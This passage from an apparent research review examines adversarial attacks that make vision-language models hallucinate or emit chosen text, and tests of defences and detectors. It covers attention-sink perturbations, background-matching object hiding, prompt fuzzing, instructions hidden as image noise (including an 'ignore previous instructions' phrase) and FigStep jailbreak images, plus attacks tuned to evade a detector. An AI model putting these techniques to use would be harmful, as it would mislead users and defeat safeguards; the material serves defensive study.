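| LLaVA-OneVision 7B | 82.0 | 43.0 | 81.5% | 60.2% |
| Phi-4 Multimodal | 73.9 | 26.7 | 76.1% | 52.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 80.5 | 26.9 | 81.0% | 52.4% |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 79.6 | 29.9 | 80.2% | 54.9% |
| InternVL3 8B | 79.8 | 27.2 | 79.5% | 54.2% |

The paper's headline figure is an average drop in caption quality of 58.37% relative to the original scores, or 44 points. Newer models were no safer than older ones, since Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3 each lost more than 50 points.

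These scores measure disruption, so a caption can lose points for being vague or incomplete as well as for being false. But some errors were clearly hallucinations. For example, a model described an altered photograph of purple flowers in a vase as a traditional costume against a wooden background. On average, 55.3% of the captions scored below 50, compared with 36.9% for FOA, the strongest earlier attack in the comparison. CHAIR or a similar score would be needed to count how many of these captions named absent objects.

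Li and colleagues trained the stand-in adapter on images and captions from the same part of MSCOCO as the test images, so the attack might be somewhat weaker on photographs from elsewhere.

### Hiding an object without leaving a gap

Someone may want to hide an object from a model, perhaps for privacy, without changing how the photograph looks to people. But models often describe a different object in its place. When researchers blurred or masked chickens beside a fence, models described dogs or cows.

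*Do Not Leave a Gap* (Guesmi and Shafique, 2026) proposes an explanation for why suppressing an object can make a model hallucinate. Suppression removes most of the information from the object's region, but the region still doesn't look like ordinary background. The language model then fills the gap with whatever its prior and the rest of the scene suggest. Object masking in contrastive decoding depends on a similar effect.

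Their own attack, published in March 2026, makes the object's region resemble the background inside the vision encoder. It has three aims:

- The region's vectors should have the same average and spread as those of the background.
- Each of these vectors should be close to a mixture of background vectors.
- The vectors outside the region should stay as they were.

If the hidden object is a dog on grass, the model should receive what looks like more grass, with no sign of a missing object. The attacker needs full access to the model and a box marking the object's position.

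The researchers tested LLaVA-1.5, BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP on images from ImageNet and MSCOCO. They counted an object as hidden if the original caption named it and the new one didn't. They also measured how much of the original caption survived and how much was new and false:

preservation = objects named in both captions / objects named in the original caption

hallucination rate = new objects that a detector can't find / objects named in the new caption

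These are the results for LLaVA-1.5 on MSCOCO. VIP is an earlier attack that suppresses attention to the object, and PRM disrupts the representation of the whole image.

| Method | Object hidden | Preservation | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masking | 100% | 41% | 59% |
| PRM | 80% | 60% | 40% |
| VIP | 88% | 48% | 52% |
| Matching the background | 95% | 82% | 18% |

In every row, the last two columns add up to 100%. The same is true of 23 of the paper's 24 results for attacked images, although the definitions don't require it. Suppose the original caption names a man, a frisbee, a tree, a bench and a dog, and the attack removes only the dog. Preservation is four out of five, or 80%, but the hallucination rate should be zero, because the new caption contains no invented objects. Calculating the rate as 100% minus preservation would instead give 20%. The published rates may therefore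 count missing objects rather than invented ones. In a separate test of the method's components on InstructBLIP, the figures don't add up to 100%, and the full method's hallucination rate is only 8%.

The examples support the explanation better than the rates do, though the researchers selected which examples to show. In a scene with a person, pigeons and a park bench, VIP hid the person but led InstructBLIP to mention a fire hydrant and describe an abstract painting. Matching the background also hid the person and kept the pigeons and the bench, but in an underwater scene it made the model report a sea urchin in place of the hidden object. Guesmi and Shafique call this a plausible substitution, but it is still an object hallucination because there is no sea urchin in the photograph.

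The perturbation budget is also much larger than in the other attacks. It is given as 0.2, which is 51/255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1. Changes of that size may be easier to notice or detect than changes of 4/255.

### Searching through ordinary inputs

Fuzzing tests software by feeding it many varied inputs until something fails. *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (August 2026) applies the idea to images and questions. Its program only needs to send inputs to a model and score the answers, so it also works on commercial systems.

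The program can add irrelevant text to a question, complicate its grammar, or cite an authority who supports a wrong answer. It can also mention a false detail and immediately deny it. It can alter images by adding stickers or text around the edges, changing the style, or supplying several processed copies. It tries combinations on a fifth of the benchmark, keeps those that cause the most hallucinations, and chooses different ones for different kinds of question.

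In one example, Gemini 3 Flash correctly reported that a picture contained no car, but answered wrongly after the program changed the picture's style and added a misleading detail to the question.

The benchmark contains 2,170 questions. These are the hallucination rates before any fuzzing:

| Model | All questions | Invented objects | Relations | Questions it should refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
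| GPT-5.2 | 27.7% | 14.5% | 28.5% | 85.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 32.2% | 22.0% | 37.0% | 86.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 29.8% | 9.5% | 27.0% | 88.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 32.7% | 14.0% | 30.0% | 98.0% |
| InternVL3.5-38B (Instruct) | 37.5% | 17.5% | 38.0% | 99.5% |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 47.3% | 21.5% | 35.5% | 100.0% |

Besides visual hallucination, the overall rate covers invented references and questions with no possible answer, such as one asking for the last digit of pi. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, had the lowest rate in the table for invented objects alone. All six models made more errors about relations than about whether an object was present.

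Fuzzing raised the overall hallucination rate from 28.2% to 34.2% for GPT-5.2 and from 29.8% to 36.5% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. (The paper gives two slightly different starting figures for GPT-5.2.) The increases are similar in size, so GPT-5.2, the commercial model, was not clearly more resistant. Fuzzing had a fairly small effect on answers to object questions, but it made answers much worse on questions that the model should refuse or whose premise it should reject.

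The scoring makes increases of six or seven points hard to interpret. When people checked a sample of the answers, the measure found 90.5% of the hallucinations, but its reported accuracy and F1 imply that only about 55% of the answers it flagged were hallucinations. Fuzzing also made the average prompt about 17 times longer. The paper notes that longer prompts tend to produce longer answers, so some of the increase may come from length.

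### Instructions placed in an image

An image can carry an instruction as visible writing or as a faint pattern of pixels. Liu and Lao cite FigStep, an attack that prints forbidden requests in an image, with a reported average success rate of 82.5% on six open models. The attack is meant to make a model comply with requests it should refuse, so its success rate doesn't measure how often the model misdescribes the image.

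In their own April 2026 experiment, Liu and Lao hid the messages. They chose seven phrases, including a web address, an advertisement and an order to ignore previous instructions. For each phrase, they computed a conspicuous image that pushed a group of open models to write it. They then used an existing tool to convert that image into faint noise, which they added to seven ordinary photographs and screenshots at ε = 16/255. They asked harmless questions about each picture with and without the noise, and compared the 6,615 pairs of answers.

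| Model | Wording changed | Meaning changed substantially | Any chosen content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 100.0% | 79.2% | 0.9% |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 100.0% | 56.2% | 1.0% |
| DeepSeek-VL-1.3B | 98.6% | 63.0% | 1.6% |
| BLIP-2 (OPT-2.7B) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Across all models, the wording changed noticeably in 66.4% of the pairs and the meaning changed substantially in 46.6%. Only 50 answers (0.76%) contained anything related to the chosen phrase, and two contained the phrase itself. The order to ignore previous instructions never worked.

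The few partial successes were often hallucinations. For a scanned shipping bill, the chosen phrase was "tell me your card number". DeepSeek-VL never wrote the phrase, but described the bill as a payment receipt with an account number, a bank name and a branch. In one of the two exact successes, Qwen2.5-VL-3B described a screenshot of program code as a web browser and included the chosen address.

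Liu and Lao used DeepSeek-V4-Pro to judge the changes in meaning and the chosen content. They checked its judgements against a "human labeller" that was in fact Claude Opus 4.7, so the reported agreement is between two language models. Liu and Lao also compared the altered pictures only with the originals, not with pictures given random noise of the same strength, so it isn't clear how much of the disruption came from the attack.

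Liu and Lao suggest that BLIP-2 may have been unaffected because its Q-Former compresses the image into 32 vectors, though they also consider its lower resolution and the noise tool as possible causes. Li and colleagues' results are evidence against a general immunity. At the same budget, their attack lowered a larger BLIP-2 model's caption score by 21 points and cut the score of MiniGPT-4, which also uses a Q-Former, by almost three-quarters. No change at all in 2,205 answers is also surprising, so it would be worth checking whether BLIP-2 was giving very short or empty replies.

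### Disruption and insertion compared

The attacks need different levels of access and change the image by very different amounts:

| Source | Access needed | Pixel limit | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| *GHOST* | An open model to search on | None, new image | The model reports an absent object |
| *Attention Hijacking* | Full | 16/255 | The model gives a chosen reply |
| Zhang and colleagues | Full | 4/255 in the main claim | The model reports a new object and denies the old one |
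| Li and colleagues | None to the tested model | 16/255 | The caption or answer gets worse |
| Guesmi and Shafique | Full, plus the object's position | 0.2, probably 51/255 | The caption no longer names an object |
| Liu and Lao | Full, to a group of open models | 16/255 | A chosen phrase, or something related, appears |

*Attention Hijacking* made the model give a chosen reply to 95.7% of unrelated questions, while Liu and Lao almost never managed this with the same budget. The main reason is probably that *Attention Hijacking* adjusted each photograph directly on the model under attack, whereas Liu and Lao passed their signal through a general tool trained for another purpose. They acknowledge that this step loses specific words. Their results show that an attacker who can disrupt a model's replies can't necessarily choose them, but they don't rule out that someone with full access to the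 model could.

Making a model repeat a sentence is also easier than making it give consistently false answers about an image. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier attack by Bailey and colleagues that, with a perturbation of 4/255, made LLaVA produce a fixed string 94% of the time but couldn't reliably make it assert a false fact. Zhang and colleagues' own strict rate at 4/255 was 38.2%, but their test was harder because the model had to give consistent false answers to three separate questions.

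## Mitigation and detection under attack

Wang and colleagues also tested their attention-sink attack on models that used one of five methods for reducing hallucination. The attack raised the hallucination rate with all five, though some methods kept part of their benefit. Other defences clean the image before the model receives it, use an encoder trained to resist attacks, or try to detect altered images and wrong answers. Most of the evidence for these defences comes from attacks with goals other than inducing hallucination.

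### Five mitigations on altered images

Two of the five methods change decoding. OPERA penalises words that continue an attention sink, and VCD subtracts the logits from a noisy copy of the image. The other three involve extra training:

- Less is More fine-tunes the model to end its answer sooner, before it starts to invent details.
- LRV-Instruction fine-tunes the model on examples that include false instructions, so that it learns to recognise them.
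- LURE trains a second model, which uses the first model's logits to find doubtful objects in a finished caption and then rewrites it.

The table shows the share of sentences that contain a hallucination (HSR), as judged by GPT-4. It includes results without mitigation for comparison.

| Model | Method | Original image | 2/255 | 5/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | None, beam search | 59.6% | 60.3% | 62.4% | 65.1% |
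| LLaVA-1.5 | None, greedy | 45.2% | 48.6% | 49.7% | 53.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | None, sampling | 48.0% | 49.8% | 52.9% | 55.7% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | OPERA | 50.3% | 53.5% | 52.3% | 55.9% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | VCD | 51.4% | 54.5% | 57.7% | 62.4% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Less is More | 43.7% | 46.2% | 47.7% | 52.8% |
| MiniGPT-4 | None, beam search | 58.1% | 61.4% | 61.0% | 64.6% |
| MiniGPT-4 | None, greedy | 54.4% | 59.4% | 57.7% | 57.4% |
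| MiniGPT-4 | None, sampling | 54.0% | 58.1% | 58.1% | 61.3% |
| MiniGPT-4 | OPERA | 43.7% | 57.1% | 60.8% | 59.0% |
| MiniGPT-4 | LRV-Instruction | 67.2% | 69.7% | 70.8% | 71.4% |
| MiniGPT-4 | LURE | 48.6% | 58.2% | 59.4% | 60.0% |

The attack raised the rate in all 18 comparisons with a mitigation in place, by an average of 7.5 points, compared with 4.3 points for these two models without mitigation. Random noise changed the rate by up to about five points without mitigation, and Wang and colleagues report no noise test with mitigation. Chance could therefore explain any one of the smaller increases, including each of the three for LRV-Instruction, but it is very unlikely to explain an increase in all 18 comparisons.

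### Whether the attack cancels the benefit

Wang and colleagues claim that the attack brings hallucination back to the level of a model without mitigation. With beam search on the original images, that baseline is 59.6% for LLaVA-1.5 and 58.1% for MiniGPT-4. On LLaVA-1.5, only VCD exceeded the baseline under attack, while OPERA and Less is More stayed below it at every budget. On MiniGPT-4, OPERA and LURE rose slightly above it. LRV-Instruction was also above it, but it had already been above it before the attack, at 67.2%.

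Whether a mitigation appears to help depends on the decoding procedure it is compared with. Wang and colleagues ran each mitigation with its default settings and don't state which procedure each one used. OPERA works within beam search, so it should be compared with the beam search rows. VCD normally uses sampling, and its 51.4% on the original images is worse than the 48.0% for sampling without mitigation. Less is More scores far better than beam search, but only 1.4 points better than greedy decoding. If it used greedy decoding, the attack more than cancelled its benefit.

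Comparing each method with an unprotected model on altered images shows more directly how much protection is left. On LLaVA-1.5, OPERA's rate was about nine points lower than beam search's, both on the original images and at 8/255. On MiniGPT-4, its advantage shrank from 14.4 points on the original images to almost nothing at 5/255 and 5.6 points at 8/255. Differences in beam width could affect both comparisons.

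VCD may even amplify the attack. Suppose an altered image raises the logit of "cup" by 0.5 in the clean pass, but the heavy noise in the distorted pass wipes out the attacker's changes and leaves that pass's logit the same. With α = 1, VCD doubles the clean logit before subtracting the distorted one, so the corrected logit rises by 1.0. Amplification would fit the results at 8/255, where the attack added 11.0 points with VCD and 7.6 with sampling alone. Testing this explanation would require comparing the logits in both passes before and after the attack.

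### Why OPERA may miss induced sinks

OPERA should be the hardest of the five methods to defeat, since it is the only one that targets attention sinks, but it still fails. Wang and colleagues suggest that this is because its designers considered only naturally occurring sinks.

The penalty formula suggests a more specific reason. OPERA can change the choice of a word only if the candidates get different penalties. In the earlier example, "car" had a logit of 2.0 and "bench" 1.8, and OPERA favoured "bench" because "bench" would give the full stop much less attention. If an altered image raised the full stop's weight in the next row to 0.9 for both words, both would get a penalty of 1.0 × 1.2 × 1.8 = 2.16. Their logits would fall to −0.16 and −0.36, so "car" would stay ahead.

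OPERA's ability to go back and choose again may not help either. If the altered image produces a new sink each time OPERA goes back, it will reach its retry limit and continue with the sink in place. If the extra errors come from damaged visual features, penalising sinks can't prevent them.

### Stopping before a sink

Wang and colleagues also tested a defence designed to counter their own attack. It monitors the attention maps and ends the answer before a sink appears, which requires full access to the model. The table shows results with greedy decoding. Quality is GPT-4's rating of the writing.

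| Model | Early stopping | Image | Words per answer | Hallucinated words | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | No | Original | 102.9 | 77.3% | 8.58 |
| InstructBLIP | Yes | Original | 46.5 | 52.6% | 5.55 |
| InstructBLIP | Yes | Altered, 8/255 | 46.3 | 70.0% | 5.28 |
| MiniGPT-4 | No | Original | 79.7 | 56.0% | 8.81 |
| MiniGPT-4 | Yes | Original | 51.1 | 53.7% | 6.39 |
| MiniGPT-4 | Yes | Altered, 8/255 | 51.9 | 59.9% | 5.69 |

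Wang and colleagues report that early stopping reduced the length of answers by 45.36% and their quality by 63.67%. The length figure matches the average for the two models, but the quality figure doesn't match the ratings, which fell by 35% for InstructBLIP and 27% for MiniGPT-4. Many sinks are full stops, so stopping before one leaves an unfinished sentence, which GPT-4 would probably mark down. Deleting the unfinished sentence might recover some of the lost quality.

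For InstructBLIP on the original images, shortening the answers removed mostly hallucinated words, so it worked better than the percentages suggest. Hallucinated words fell from 78 to about 24 per answer, while other words fell only from about 25 to 22. MiniGPT-4 lost more useful text, as its non-hallucinated words fell from 35 to about 24 per answer.

The attack raised the share of hallucinated words in InstructBLIP's shortened answers, which end before the first sink the program found, by 10.5 to 17.4 points, depending on the budget, compared with about one point in its full answers. If sinks caused the extra errors, text that ends before the first sink should have been largely unaffected. Either the program missed many of the sinks, or the attack causes errors in some other way, such as by making objects harder to recognise.

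### Cleaning the image and strengthening the encoder

A defence could also purify the image, removing an attacker's changes before the language model writes anything. *Fighting Fire with Fire (F3)* (2025) notes that most purification methods come from research on purely visual models and rely on steps such as random resizing, padding or compression. According to the paper, these methods often protect vision-language models poorly or take too much computation. F3 needs no training. *Diffusion-based Cumulative Adversarial Purification for Vision Language Models* (2025) instead uses a diffusion model to clean the image.

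Purification may restore a correct label or a recognisable caption without preventing invented objects. A direct test would compare CHAIR scores on images from the attention-sink attack before and after purification. It would also include unaltered photographs, because a process that removes faint patterns may also remove small objects and cause new errors. Purification is unlikely to help against *GHOST*, whose images mislead models through visible cues rather than faint noise.

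Developers can also train the vision encoder to resist altered images. In adversarial training, they compute altered versions of the training images and teach the encoder to treat them like the originals. *Robust-LLaVA* (2025) reports significant benefits from doing this on a large scale before connecting the encoder to the language model. Defending the encoder makes sense against the attention-sink attack, because that attack transferred best between models with the same type of encoder.

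*Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (June 2026) compared adversarially trained image encoders on POPE. Models hallucinated objects much less with AdvXL-G or AdvXL-H than with FARE, a version of CLIP fine-tuned to resist attacks. Combining robust encoders with an ordinary CLIP encoder helped further. POPE's standard photographs are unaltered, so a good score on them shows that an encoder still recognises objects after adversarial training. Testing whether it prevents induced hallucination would require images altered to cause hallucination.

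### Detecting altered images

If a system can recognise an altered image, it can refuse to answer or request another photograph. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, October 2026) presented a detector for models like CLIP, which don't write answers. The detector compares an image with 70 general prompts about animals, vehicles, people, food, objects, scenes and plants, and the 70 similarity scores form the image's response profile.

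The detector also applies weak changes to the image, such as a small shift or mild blur, and measures how much the image's similarity profile changes. Suppose a photograph has similarities of 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10 to three prompts, and a small shift changes them to 0.29, 0.21 and 0.10. The distance between the two profiles is √(0.01² + 0.01²), or 0.014. An altered image's similarities might change from 0.22, 0.27 and 0.12 to 0.27, 0.22 and 0.11, a distance of 0.071. A small neural network combines this distance with other measures, 43 numbers in total, and classifies the image as altered or unaltered.

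On CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs, the detector caught 92.85% of the altered images and wrongly flagged 5% of the unaltered ones. The attack was PGD, which adjusts the pixels in repeated small steps, and it was not designed to evade the detector. This false-alarm rate would be a problem if attacks were rare. If 100 out of 100,000 uploaded images were altered, the detector would catch about 93 of them and wrongly flag 4,995 others, so only about one alarm in 55 would be real.

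Vashagh and Razavi-Far also tested the detector against attackers who knew about it and adjusted their images to evade it. The table gives the AUC for distinguishing altered from unaltered images.

| Attack | CIFAR-10: detector ignored | CIFAR-10: detector targeted | STL-10: detector ignored | STL-10: detector targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.989 | 0.824 | 0.980 | 0.860 |
| CW | 0.996 | 0.786 | 0.982 | 0.814 |
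| Flow | 0.999 | 0.769 | 0.995 | 0.841 |

CW searches for a small change that still causes an error, and Flow moves pixels slightly instead of recolouring them. When attackers targeted the detector, its average AUC was 0.793 on CIFAR-10 and 0.838 on STL-10, a second set of photographs. This was a separate experiment that used a different procedure, so the attackers' knowledge may not explain the whole drop. In the same experiment, the detector still did better than four older ones, which averaged between 0.648 and 0.752. Vashagh and Razavi-Far give no false-alarm rate for this harder test.

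All of these attacks aimed to make CLIP assign the wrong class to an image, but an attack on a caption may leave the overall subject intact. LLaVA-1.5's caption of the altered breakfast photograph still described a person at a table with a bowl of cereal, and an image like that might have an almost normal response profile. PIP, an earlier detector cited by Vashagh and Razavi-Far, is closer to this problem. It gives a large vision-language model an irrelevant question about the image and checks the model's attention for unusual patterns.

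### Detecting wrong answers

In February 2026, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Misbehaviors of Large Vision-Language Models by Evidential Uncertainty Quantification*, took a different approach and looked for wrong answers, whether or not anyone had altered the image. The method treats each number in the vector from which the model computes its logits as evidence for or against each candidate token j, and adds up the evidence on both sides. It then calculates two kinds of uncertainty:

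conflict = Σⱼ (support for j) × (opposition to j)

ignorance = Σⱼ exp(−e⁻ⱼ)

The support and opposition are ratios derived from the totals, and e⁻ⱼ is the total evidence against token j. Conflict is high when the same token has strong evidence both for and against it. Ignorance is high when the model has little evidence against many candidates. A token with no evidence against it adds 1 to the ignorance sum, while one with e⁻ⱼ = 3 adds 0.05. The method averages each measure over all tokens in the answer.

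Huang and colleagues tested four open models, including Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL2.5-8B. They used AUC to measure how well each score separates wrong answers from correct ones, not how well it detects altered images. For natural hallucinations in POPE and R-Bench, conflict had an average AUC of 0.761, only slightly better than the 0.742 for the entropy of the model's word probabilities. On adversarial images, conflict reached 0.836 and ignorance 0.861, compared with 0.717 for the best older method.

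On adversarial images, the AUC of ignorance varied widely between models, from 0.702 for InternVL2.5 to 0.999 for MoF-Models-7B. Huang and colleagues conclude that conflict is the better sign of hallucination, but on InternVL2.5 conflict scored 0.611 and ignorance scored 0.768.

An AUC covers all possible thresholds, so it doesn't imply any particular false-alarm rate. The two attacks used to make the adversarial images, ANDA and PGN, are older than the detector, so they couldn't have been designed to evade it. An attacker who knew about the detector could try to lower the uncertainty while changing the answer. An attack that makes a false reply highly probable, as *Attention Hijacking* does, might lower the uncertainty without aiming to.

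### Signals that depend on word position

Other detectors score each word as the model writes it. In October 2026, *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* examined whether seven of them respond to the image or only to where a word appears in the caption. Hallucinations tend to come late in a caption, so the paper also tested a rule that simply treats later words as more suspicious. Averaged over six models, this rule had an AUC of 0.797 for invented objects, close to the best detector's 0.813. On LLaVA-1.5 13B, scoring words by their position divided by the caption's length gave an AUC of 0.846, higher than any of the seven detectors.

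Two of the detectors rely on attention. SVAR adds up a word's attention to the image, and PAS adds up its attention to the earlier words of the caption. To measure how much these scores depend on a word's position in the caption, the researchers deleted the sentences before an object word in one test and replaced them with uninformative text in another. Both changes remove the earlier information, but only deletion moves the object word much closer to the start. By comparing the two results, the researchers estimated that position accounted for about 93% of the fall in SVAR's score after deletion and 98% of the fall in PAS's.

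The researchers then kept LLaVA-1.5 13B's captions but replaced the photographs with a blank grey image. A detector that relies on the image should no longer be able to separate real objects from invented ones, but SVAR and PAS did almost as well as before. The detectors based on the model's word probabilities fell to chance or below. When the researchers asked the model to describe the smallest and least obvious objects first, hallucinations came earlier in the caption, and SVAR and PAS fell close to chance.

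These changes to the image and prompt weren't attacks, and the scores were again AUCs and similar measures without a fixed false-alarm rate. But the attention-sink attack could cause the same problem, since it added errors to the first part of InstructBLIP's captions in the early-stopping experiment. It also changes the attention weights that SVAR and PAS measure. A stronger sink makes both true and false words attend more to the earlier text, so PAS might flag words throughout the caption rather than just the invented objects.

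Combining detectors may reduce the dependence on position. Adding all seven to the position rule raised the AUC on LLaVA-1.5 13B from 0.83 to 0.89. Five of them, including the two that use only the model's output probabilities, contributed something beyond position, but SVAR and PAS did not.
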